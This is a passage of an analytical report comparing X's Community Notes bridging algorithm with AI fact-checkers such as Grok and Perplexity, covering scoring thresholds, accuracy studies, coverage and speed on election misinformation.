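Even a note that both sides like may not have enough ratings. Laprevotte shows how the penalty creates this requirement. Subtracting the overall average, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term from a rating leaves a residual, the part that counts towards the note. For a note with k ratings:

note score = mean residual × k / (k + 8.97)

This is the same as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings whose residual is zero. They pull the score strongly toward zero when a note has few real ratings and have little effect once it has hundreds. To reach a score of 0.40, a note needs a mean residual of about 0.76 if it has 10 ratings, 0.58 if it has 20 and 0.47 if it has 50. In the ballot example, where the overall average is 0.2, the largest possible residual is 0.8, so a note with ten ratings would need almost every rater to mark it helpful.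 A note with a mean residual of 0.55 would score 0.29 after ten ratings and reach 0.40 at its 24th.

This caution is reasonable because ten favorable ratings may come from chance or from a group of friends. But the number of ratings also depends on how many contributors see the post, which has nothing to do with whether the note is right. A false claim about a small county could fool many local voters even if fewer than 24 contributors rate the note on it.

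Laprevotte estimated how many notes this affects by refitting the main model to X's public data. Of the 529,847 notes that still needed more ratings but passed all the main model's other checks, 33.7% had a high enough mean residual but too few ratings. Waiting often doesn't help. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day, and 68.8% received none after their third. Laprevotte proposes instead comparing a new note's support with that of notes X has already shown.

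A favourable rating can also lower a note's score, because it adds to the count as well as to the support. The note that has just reached 0.40 has 24 ratings with a mean residual of 0.55. If a 25th rater of ordinary generosity marks it somewhat helpful, the rating is worth 0.5 and its residual is 0.3, which is above zero but below the 0.40 that the note needs on average. The score drops to 0.397, and the note no longer qualifies to be shown.

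Support from a like-minded rater can do the same in another way. If the new rating makes the note's support look more tied to viewpoint, the fit may shift some of the earlier support from the note score to the viewpoint term. Contributors can't reasonably be expected to foresee either effect when they choose a rating.

### What X has added since

The current software runs several models alongside the main one. Andreou and Sirivianos list an expansion model, models for particular topics, and models for groups of raters that X defines by region, country or language. Like the main model, each uses a single viewpoint factor.

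In November 2025 X added another scorer, called the Gaussian scorer, which runs after the main model and can approve notes with fewer ratings. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a new scoring method that X announced that month as a pilot, in response to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. The addition seems to affect which notes are shown. Laprevotte found that only 59.2% of the notes X had shown from November 2025 to August 2026 met both conditions of the refitted main model. That refit reproduces X's own model only moderately well, so the other 40.8% can't all be attributed to the added scorers. Still, a note's score in the main model is no longer enough to be sure whether X will show it.

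X also holds back each newly qualified note for 30 to 60 minutes, called the stabilisation period, while more people rate it. This makes it less likely that a note will appear because a few early raters liked it and then disappear when others rate it, but it also delays every good note. X uses other components to look for groups of accounts that rate together and to try to predict which notes will later lose their status.

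New ratings can change whether X shows a note until two weeks after someone writes it, when its status locks permanently. The lock protects an established correction from later campaigns against it. But if the county published a corrected roll three weeks after the election, raters could no longer change the status of a note that relied on the old roll.

### How many kinds of disagreement?

A single viewpoint factor can represent only one division among raters. Wojcik and colleagues chose one factor because their dataset was small and a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. However, Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, report that the production system still uses one.

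Goyal and colleagues defend using a single factor by pointing to the US Congress, where one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes and a second has added almost nothing since the early 2000s. They also warn that extra factors might capture noise and make the note scores less reliable, because a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes.

The noise argument is serious, but it can be tested. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted models with different numbers of factors and used each to predict ratings they had held back. Adding a second factor reduced the prediction error by 6.0%, which would not happen if it captured only noise. Adding a third reduced the error by only 0.3%. The comparison with Congress is less persuasive. Members of strongly polarised parties tend to vote along party lines even when they differ on several underlying issues, but people who rate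 notes are not subject to party whips.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Notes about Covid vaccines and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre, while notes on immigration, the topic that divides left and right most sharply, lie near it. This interpretation is plausible but not established, because it is based on the notes' topics and not on a direct measure of anyone's trust. Part of the dimension may instead reflect region, language or how lenient raters are.

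Whatever the second dimension represents, notes that divide raters along it are much less likely to be shown. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those with the most. Adding a second factor to the model would not be enough to get the hidden notes shown, because they score low in the two-factor model too, so X would also have to change its rule. Requiring agreement across both divisions would hide even more notes, while accepting agreement across either one would show more, including notes that large groups of raters reject.

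Raters' disagreements about election notes run almost entirely along the left-right dimension. This suggests that the second division is unlikely to block a note that cites election officials, even though some people in every party distrust those officials. Trust in officials may still matter for the ballot post, but in the United States it may now be so closely tied to party that the existing factor already captures much of it.

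Bridging's design creates a problem for contentious subjects. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the system might fail to show good notes on them and, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.7% of all notes. The gap was smaller in Britain, France and Germany, at 2.7 to 4 points. Notes about scams and impersonation, which anger people of all parties, reached Helpful status 39% of the time. Election notes may also be worse on average, so these rates don't measure how many accurate notes the system withheld.

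Outside the United States, the same software has to find a different political division. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in 13 countries by placing X users on a political map according to which members of parliament they followed. They checked whether a user's position along the country's main division predicted the sign of the viewpoint factor on notes about that user's posts. Scores averaged 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. The software had found the main division in each country without that division being specified in advance. In Japan and Brazil, it combined left and right with attitudes towards elites. A note displayed in those two countries has therefore bridged a somewhat different division from one displayed in the United States, even though readers see the same label.

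A more basic obstacle for small language communities is a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the median note in Greek had 19 ratings, compared with 37 across all languages, and that X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment. They recommend recruiting more raters in these languages instead of lowering the threshold, because small communities are where an organised group could most easily assemble enough accounts to get a note shown.

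## How accurate each system is

There is no neutral standard for measuring accuracy on contested political facts. Researchers usually compare an assistant's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, but the professionals often disagree. Renault and his co-authors hired fact-checkers to rate posts that users had asked Grok or Perplexity about. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on an early set of 100 posts and 59.3% on a later set of 188.

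Fact-checkers sometimes disagree with each other, which limits how often any arbiter can agree with them, so an arbiter's agreement rate is not the same as its accuracy. Suppose a post can receive one of three ratings and each fact-checker picks the right one 75% of the time. If all mistakes are independent and split evenly between the two wrong ratings, two fact-checkers will agree on about 59% of posts. An arbiter that was always right would agree with a given fact-checker only 75% of the time, and one that agreed 58% of the time would be right about 73% of the time. These figures don't estimate anyone's actual accuracy, and real fact-checkers' mistakes are probably not independent because they read many of the same sources.

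### Grok, Perplexity and the professionals

Wack and Warren report the newest results from Renault's team, which appear in a version of the working paper dated September 2026 and retitled *Fact-checking using AI*. On the 188 posts, Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which the three fact-checkers agreed with each other. On posts like these, replacing one fact-checker with Grok would have changed the ratings about as much as replacing them with another fact-checker.

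The earlier results, in the version of *@Grok Is This True?* that David Rand announced in February 2026, were less favourable. The public Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the professionals' 64.0%. Only the API versions of Grok did not differ significantly from the professionals. Between the two versions of the paper, Grok's shortfall shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, partly because its agreement rose and partly because agreement among the fact-checkers fell. In a sample of 100 posts, chance can easily move such percentages by five points, so the larger sample deserves more weight. It is still small, and Grok-3 is old by late-2026 standards.

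Contradictions between assistants give some evidence of how often they err, even without an answer key. Grok and Perplexity flatly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts both rated. If both were judging the same claim each time, at least one was wrong in each of these cases, so their error rates across all the posts both rated averaged at least 6.8%. The average would be higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

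Wack and Warren ran a similar check on requests from early 2026. They drew 200 records for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts and had a Perplexity model with web search judge whether each post's central claim was accurate. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it disagreed with 15.8% of Grok's true verdicts and 20.2% of its false ones. By the same reasoning, the two models' error rates averaged at least 9%. Perplexity also reached a conclusion on 167 of the mixed posts and judged 100 of them accurate, so some of Grok's mixed verdicts may have been too cautious.

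Other AI models also disagree with each other. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz gave five frontier models 1,000 claims submitted by its users, and the models did not all agree on 63% of them. Five models are less likely to all agree than two, and Lenz has a commercial interest in the subject. But the study tested claims from real users, and similar scores on public benchmarks can hide this kind of disagreement.

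Accuracy could also be measured against displayed notes. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misinformation, takes its labels from notes with Helpful status, and annotators may not use outside knowledge to override a note. Any mistake in a note is therefore counted as correct, so the benchmark can't help determine whether notes or models are more accurate.

Glauser cites a finding from the first version of Renault's paper that the AI bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. The same difficulty affects this finding. Some of these conflicts are surely errors by the bots, but others may not be about facts. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details and did not dispute the central claim. The second version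 of the ballot post could easily produce this kind of mismatch.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's ratings

DeVerna and Yan used a much larger answer key, PolitiFact's archive, but set a harder task. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's exact rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked enough information. A model that answered "Mostly true" when PolitiFact had chosen "True" earned no credit, although few users would feel misled. Low scores therefore exaggerate how often a model would call a false claim true.

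Without search, the standard models scored low, with a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one reasoning model from Google did slightly worse than its standard counterpart.

Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it. The links in the answers may explain the difference. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. One of the two Gemini models gave a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers, and the other never did. Much of the benefit of search in this test probably came from looking up PolitiFact's answer.

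The PolitiFact summaries made the task easier because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six that the software retrieved for a claim included the right article 98% of the time. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, an account of the study for general readers, reports a best macro F1 of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. A model with a database of fact-checks could be useful when politicians repeat claims that someone has already checked, but not for the ballot post on the day after the election, when no one has published a fact-check of it. DeVerna and Yan acknowledge that their results may not carry over to breaking news.

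The researchers also examined the sources that OpenAI's search models cited. Of those NewsGuard had rated, nearly 99% were "Generally Credible", but the mix leaned left, as measured by which party's supporters had shared each site on Twitter. The lean remained when the researchers removed PolitiFact from the data. They could not tell whether it came from the models, the search tools or a link between a site's reliability and its audience's politics. A model that relies mainly on outlets popular with one camp will tend to repeat those outlets' mistakes.

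The 15 models included GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, four versions of Gemini 2.0, three of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. None was a version of Grok, and the newest dates from March 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores are a poor guide to what the best assistants can do now.

Stronger models know more, but their accuracy also depends on how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The questions test general factual knowledge, so the rates may differ for political claims, especially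 when a model can search.

Such differences greatly affect precision. For example, two models might each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If one gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 20 and declines the rest, it publishes about 92 answers, of which 13% are wrong. If the second gives wrong answers to only 4% of its other 20, it publishes about 81 answers, of which 1% are wrong. The second model publishes just as many correct answers and about 11 fewer wrong ones.

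### How often displayed notes are right

The best-known accuracy figure for Community Notes comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego. The researchers collected 45,783 notes from the year to December 2023 that mentioned terms related to vaccines or Covid. They found 657 that addressed Covid vaccination and, with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205 of them for accuracy. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, 97.5% of the sampled notes were entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate.

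Other accounts, including CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, give 97%, a difference due only to rounding. In the sample of 205, about 200 notes were accurate, four were partially accurate and one was inaccurate. Reviewers agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before discussing their differences, far more often than the fact-checkers who rated political posts did. Agreement was easier partly because almost every note was right and partly because medical research gave reviewers a firmer basis for judging accuracy.

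The result is good evidence about the accuracy of published notes on one favourable topic. Ayers and colleagues were studying how X countered vaccine misinformation in public, so they sampled notes attached to posts, which raters on both sides had already approved. The study can't measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden or how many false posts received no note. The topic also helped, because the notes mostly corrected obvious misinformation, with 51% addressing supposed side effects and 37% addressing conspiracy theories. Even the label "partially accurate" referred to conclusions that scientists still debate. A dispute over election records has no comparable body of research to settle it.

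There is less evidence on the accuracy of political notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between the notes X selects and expert fact-checkers' classifications, but a note can agree with fact-checkers that a post is misleading and still contain errors. DW's fact check *Are X's community notes fueling misinformation?* describes an inaccurate note about the legal credentials of Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert. Albanese had never taken the bar exam, as she admitted in an interview, but she studied law and has published on international law. One flawed note does not establish an error rate, but it shows how a note can start from a true detail and still mislead.

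The most detailed study of election notes, *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, measured how often accurate notes were not displayed. It covered 283 misleading posts about the US election from January to August 2024, each with more than 150 ratings across its notes. On 209 of the posts, or 74%, the researchers found an accurate note that X was not displaying. They counted a note as accurate if it explained why the post was wrong, cited a reputable source and matched an independent fact check. When a post had several notes, they picked the best one.

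This method works well for finding good notes that raters failed to approve, and the researchers found many. It can't measure what share of displayed notes are accurate, because the researchers searched for accurate notes instead of sampling displayed ones at random. The standard also depends on professional fact-checkers, whom many of the dissenting raters would probably reject. Keith Coleman defended the strict threshold in The Spokesman-Review in October 2024, saying that thousands of notes on elections and politics had passed it that year and that their quality made them effective. Those notes may well be accurate, but nobody appears to have checked a random sample of them, as Ayers and colleagues did with notes on vaccines.

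### A thousand doubted posts

High precision and high coverage can produce very different results, as the table illustrates with 1,000 posts that users doubted. In Wack and Warren's data, 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about displayed a community note, or 33 of the 1,000. Grok called the claim true or false on 77.9% of the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered its answer, or about 780 of the 1,000. Nobody has measured the error rates on these posts, so the table applies hypothetical rates of 10% and 20% to both systems.

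| Per 1,000 doubted posts | Posts with an answer | Wrong at a 10% error rate | Wrong at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed notes | 33 | 3 | 7 |
| True or false AI verdicts | 780 | 78 | 156 |

If political notes were as accurate as the vaccine notes, about one of the 33 would contain an error. The AI arbiter would give at least 624 correct answers, far more than the notes could, but also 78 or 156 wrong ones. The figure of 780 verdicts may be somewhat high, because Wack and Warren could not recover an answer for every post and have a clear verdict for only 65% of the posts in their sample. If Grok gave no clear verdict on the rest, the table should show 650 verdicts, with 65 or 130 errors.

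Which system does better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with silence. Net benefit can be measured as the good done by correct answers minus the harm done by wrong ones. If all 33 notes are correct and the AI arbiter has a 20% error rate, the arbiter has the greater net benefit unless one wrong verdict does as much harm as about four correct ones do good. At a 10% error rate, the figure is nearly nine. A reader might accept that risk when checking a celebrity quote but not when deciding whether an election was stolen. Wrong verdicts do some harm, since DeVerna and Yan cite earlier experimental evidence that inaccurate or poorly justified fact checks can make people worse at judging headlines.

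The comparison is also slightly unfair to Community Notes, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to which it gave a clear verdict to be true. If that is roughly right, about half of the doubted posts were true, and Community Notes could not have confirmed them. Its coverage of posts that needed correcting would then be closer to 7% than to 3%, which is still low.

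### Why agreement between opponents might track truth

Bridging selects notes that political opponents both find helpful, in the hope that such notes will usually be accurate. This depends on three assumptions. The first is that raters' political biases push in opposite directions, so they cancel out when both sides approve a note. The second is that raters check a note against its sources, so their judgement responds to evidence as well as to politics. The third is that raters' errors are independent, so the two sides will seldom make the same mistake.

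An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. It has 1,000 accurate and 1,000 inaccurate notes, all of which favor one camp. A rater from that camp approves 90% of the accurate notes and 70% of the inaccurate ones, while a rater from the other camp approves 30% and 5%. If the two judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Outcome | Accurate notes | Inaccurate notes | Share accurate |
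|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters approve | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| Only the friendly rater approves | 630 | 665 | 49% |

Approval from both raters is strong evidence that a note is accurate, mostly because the hostile rater had a reason to refuse. But the hostile rater's refusal is almost no evidence that a note is inaccurate. Half of all the notes were accurate, compared with 49% of those that only the friendly rater approves. Readers therefore have good reason to trust a displayed note, but no reason to distrust one that was hidden because the hostile rater refused it.

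The premise that raters have opposing biases has good support. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that US contributors on one side of the viewpoint scale tended to approve notes on left-leaning accounts' posts and reject notes on right-leaning accounts' posts, while contributors on the other side did the reverse. But bridging cancels only the bias that divides raters along this scale, not biases that both sides share. Everyone who rates notes has chosen to volunteer on X, which can bias both sides in the same way, and raters in the same country may share assumptions about a foreign enemy or an unpopular company.

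The evidence that raters check sources is more indirect. In research that Andreou and Sirivianos summarise, a link to an external source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33. Raters also gave lower marks to notes that cited highly biased sources, whichever side the source favoured. This suggests that raters consider where a note's information comes from, but it does not establish that they open the link or compare it with the note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found at least one link in 96.2% of the notes they analysed, so a link alone does little to distinguish a careful note from a careless one.

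The weakest premise is that raters judge notes independently. Raters on both sides read the same note and, if they check it, the same linked page. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports earlier findings that most of the sources cited in notes were trustworthy, left-leaning news outlets. If one of those outlets makes a mistake, conservatives and liberals who accept the article will all be wrong. X's reliability filter may add to the problem, because it favours raters whose past judgements matched the eventual outcome.

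Even a modest amount of shared error makes approval by both raters much less reliable. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 inaccurate notes in the example cite an official-looking page that is wrong but that everyone believes. Both raters would then approve about 132 inaccurate notes instead of 35, and the share of notes approved by both that are accurate would fall from 89% to 67%.

### A falsehood that both camps believe

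Suppose the county's published election-day roll listed 61,000 registered voters because of a typo, and the true number was 51,000. The post claiming that the county counted more ballots than it had registered voters would then be right. A note citing the official figure would be wrong, but raters from both camps could check the link, find the number and mark the note helpful in good faith.

The algorithm cannot detect this, because a correct note would get the same ratings. A county clerk who knew about the error could rate the note unhelpful, but the algorithm would treat that as a single dissenting rating among many others. An AI arbiter that read the same page would make the same mistake.

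An AI arbiter has an advantage when raters with different viewpoints share a popular belief that specialists have already refuted. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher whom Glauser interviewed, thinks AI can be very helpful with well-debunked conspiracy theories and often-repeated myths. A large model's training data probably includes the refutation, which most raters may never have seen.

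On contested political facts, a mistaken belief that both camps share threatens the evidence behind a note more than the main claim. One camp disputes the main claim by definition and so has a motive to look for the flaw, but neither has much reason to question a routine figure that both accept.

### A truth that one camp rejects

The opposite case is much more common in politics, and a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026 is an unusually clear example. Posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative candidate, had received none of them. DiResta (2026) explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that the Associated Press's automated feed had loaded one group of candidates about 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between.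 Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his two main rivals.

Public evidence from people with different political loyalties contradicted the rumour. County records and independent data services showed votes for Pratt. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, reviewed the official records and called the claim false. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked it, and X displayed none of them. NoteTracker, a research tool from Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of them as having no consensus among raters, rather than too few ratings.

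Judged by precision alone, Community Notes made no errors about the rumour, because X displayed none of the 60 notes on it. Eight of those notes defended the rumour. A drafting tool run by X also produced a mistaken note at first, because it confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown but did not check what the screenshot meant. X did not display that note either.

The outcome matches the second row of the table above, where the hostile camp's refusal is almost no evidence about whether a note is accurate. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) makes the same criticism in general terms, arguing that the agreement rule can suppress fact checks on politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear. The designers' defence, that a note has little point if it won't inform its readers, is weak here because many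 people who saw the rumour had probably not made up their minds.

The problem isn't limited to one party's posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti calculated what share of posts with a proposed note ended up displaying one. It was 3% for Elon Musk, less than 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign, and much higher for parody and entertainment accounts. Some of the notes proposed for Musk's and the campaign's posts were surely poor, but raters seem to find agreement harder when a post's author is divisive.

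Grok did not clearly handle the Pratt rumour better than Community Notes at first. It called the supposed result anomalous, while allowing that the data "might be incomplete", and disputed the rumour with accurate information only after corrections were available to it. Meanwhile, some contributors wrote notes that simply cited Grok as saying the post was correct. Once Grok had the evidence, sceptical users could not block its correct answer, but users who notice an error in its answers also have no vote on what it tells others.

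### Silence and repeated errors

All users of a given AI assistant rely on the same model, so one faulty source can mislead many of them. In June 2025 a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts that answer users on X also called it true.

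Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems. Full Fact lists 33 errors that models made before its fact checks appeared, and in 12 of them, models from at least two companies made the same mistake. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted as real an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window and a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Most of the errors concerned images or video, so models may be less likely to fail together on a claim about voter numbers. Still, their errors are not independent, so agreement among several assistants is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who checked separately.

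A missing note does less harm than a confident error, but it can still mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues on the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false headlines make false headlines without warnings more believable. If notes work the same way, a reader who often sees them on fake photographs may take the lack of a note on the ballot post as a sign that nobody found anything wrong with it.

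New evidence also affects the two failures differently. A published fact check sometimes corrects a model's error, as it did for every model that had accepted the fake aircraft picture. In the Pratt case, raters remained deadlocked despite county records, professional fact checks and a statement from a Trump-appointed prosecutor.

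## Speed, coverage and reach

Wack and Warren made the most direct comparison of the two systems' speed and coverage by following both on the same posts. They collected a random tenth of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used their search phrases. They excluded posts that had since disappeared, as well as posts that were replies, because contributors rarely write notes on replies. For the remaining 29,294 posts, they looked up every note in the data that X released on 1 October 2026, so each post had at least seven months to attract one.

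### One minute and seven hours

Grok's median reply came 59 seconds after the question. Contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, and 3.3% had a displayed note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first sampled question to Grok, and a tenth took more than 41 hours. The sample holds only a tenth of the questions, so someone had probably asked Grok about many of these posts earlier, and the true gap may be longer.

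Writing the notes took little of that time. Among posts that attracted any note, 45.5% had one before the first question to Grok, and the median first note came half an hour after that question. Most of these posts never displayed a note, so the two medians can't simply be subtracted, but the delay seems to come mainly from waiting for ratings. X's procedures add about an hour. Laprevotte allows 20 minutes for new ratings to reach the scoring software and 45 minutes for the stabilisation period, so even a note that every rater liked immediately would miss the first hour of the ballot post's spread.

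Notes are nonetheless quicker than professional fact-checks have been. Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 midterms, when the median fact-check came four days after a misleading story appeared. The same paper cites an average of 26 hours between a post and the display of its note. That is much longer than 7.3 hours, partly because it is counted from the post rather than from the first question, and partly because a few very late notes raise an average more than a median.

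Popular posts are far more likely to have a note. In the fifth of Wack and Warren's sample with the most likes, 34.4% of posts had a note and 6.2% had one that was displayed, compared with 1.2% and 0.1% in the least-liked fifth. But among posts with a note, only about 18% in the most-liked fifth had one displayed, compared with 27% in the middle fifth.

Politics has a similar problem, because contributors often write notes on political posts but seldom agree on them. They wrote notes on 20.2% of posts about politics and government, compared with 15.2% of posts about technology, yet only 2.7% of the political posts displayed a note, compared with 5.1% of the technology posts. Among posts that had notes written, 13% of those about politics displayed one, compared with 34% of those about technology.

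The comparison favours Grok on coverage, which was bound to be high because the sample includes only posts that somebody asked Grok about. Grok doesn't respond to a false post unless somebody asks, whereas a displayed note also reaches readers who had no doubts about the post. Wack and Warren add that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times, which it did not do during the study. This limit is likely to apply on election night.

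Grok's fast answers are also hard to check. Only 30.4% of them gave a link or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. A reader who doubts the county's officials can't easily check an answer like "reports indicate that the claim is false". Notes are much easier to check because nearly all of them contain a link.

### True posts that no note can confirm

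Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them true, meaning only that its reply affirmed the claim. Wack and Warren used their Perplexity check to adjust for disagreement between the two models and got 50.2%, plus or minus about four percentage points. This adjustment would not correct mistakes that both models made. But even if Grok was wrong about a third of the posts it affirmed, at least a third of the 19,042 would still be true.

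Community Notes can't reassure a reader who doubts a true post. Contributors can mark a post "not misleading" and explain why, and others can rate that note, but X never shows it under the post. Wack and Warren traced this to two lines of settings in the scoring code that X had published by August 2026. Two rules can promote a note to Helpful status, and both exclude notes that confirm a post, whatever their ratings. The rules that reject notes still apply to confirming notes, so raters can get one rejected but not displayed.

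The exclusion dates from the pilot. In March 2022, Twitter stopped giving confirming notes any status because, it said, raters often marked them as unnecessary. It resumed rating them later that year but left out Helpful status. Twitter's explanation fits the data poorly, since for notes written in 2021, raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 4.2% of their unhelpful ratings of confirming notes, compared with 17.4% for notes that called a post misleading. X plans to allow Helpful status for confirming notes eventually, according to its documentation.

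Contributors still write confirming notes. Wack and Warren found 2,981 of them, 27.3% of all the notes in their sample, on 1,557 of the posts. Raters marked confirming notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. Wack and Warren therefore suggest that X test displaying confirming notes that meet the same standards of evidence and agreement.

Caution is warranted because, according to their appendix, contributors wrote confirming notes on a larger share of the posts that Grok judged false (6.6%) than of those it judged true (5.0%). Raters also marked the notes on the supposedly false posts helpful slightly more often, 62.2% of the time against 58.6%. Either Grok was wrong about many of these posts or contributors often vouch for false ones. People may write confirming notes mainly to oppose notes that call a post misleading, which would concentrate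 confirming notes on disputed posts. The helpfulness figures are raw ratings, not note scores, so they don't show how many confirming notes would pass the bridging test or how many of those would be right.

Even an accurate confirmation could mislead. In the second version of the ballot post, the county did add 10,900 names to its roll. A note confirming the number would be correct, but it could also make the hint of fraud more believable. Wack and Warren recommend testing whether confirmations increase confidence in posts that are misleading in context.

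Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculate that 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". Wisconsin Watch is an exception at 73.7%, and unlike the others, it answers questions that readers send in. This suggests that the share is low elsewhere because of which claims fact-checkers choose, not which claims people doubt. Grok's ability to confirm a true post is therefore an advantage. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 articles on experiments, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

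### The cost of requiring agreement

The Los Angeles rumour about Spencer Pratt's missing votes shows how much a partisan dispute can reduce coverage. One post with 4.6 million views used a misleading screenshot from the night of 3 June 2026 to claim fraud. Elon Musk and a member of Congress helped spread the story, and eventually the president did too. DiResta downloaded the proposed notes on 10 June and reported in October that none had yet cleared the rating process.

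Neither a shortage of ratings nor a lack of public evidence explains this result. Clumsy wording can't easily explain it, because 51 accurate notes by different people and programs, 13 of them written entirely by AI, would probably have included a tactful one. DiResta concludes that when one faction is motivated to believe a claim, disagreement between parties can effectively block a basic fact check.

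Other responses to the rumour came faster. Prediction markets had been paying some influencers to post about the election, and DiResta notes that one of these companies, Kalshi, asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the result. DiResta also thinks Twitter would probably have labelled the posts in 2020 or 2022, when it checked such claims against official records. Many readers dismissed those labels as biased, so labels wouldn't have settled the argument, but they would have shown the county's figures to everyone who saw the posts.

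One rumour can't establish how often this happens. NewsGuard's study of the 2026 midterms covers more claims, but published accounts of it are incomplete. The Straits Times reports that NewsGuard identified "dozens" of posts advancing false election claims, that 13 of them carried notes, and that 93.1% of the claims went unflagged. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the percentage as a share of posts. That must be right, because NewsGuard was following only 27 claims, and no whole number of claims out of 27 comes to 93.1%. If the 13 posts with notes were the remaining 6.9%, the sample was about 188 posts.

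In the same report's sample, posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims had no notes, and all 13 notes were on posts about the other four. One false post claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk's account spread at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

NewsGuard chose claims that it had already found to be false and worth tracking, and then posts that spread them, so the sample was not random. As EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out, the AFP news agency's report on the study gave no sample size, dates or method. Some posts may have been so recent that a note was still gathering ratings. The study also can't separate posts where raters disagreed about a note from posts where nobody wrote one.

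Other samples nevertheless give similar results. By NewsGuard's figures, 6.9% of false posts had a displayed note. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false, and on 5.5% of those about politics. The 2024 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found accurate notes displayed on 20 of 283 misleading election posts, or 7.1%. According to The Spokesman-Review, that study included only posts on which someone had already proposed a note, which should have raised the figure. The close match is partly coincidence, since the studies chose their posts differently, but together they suggest that well over nine in ten false political posts on X display no note.

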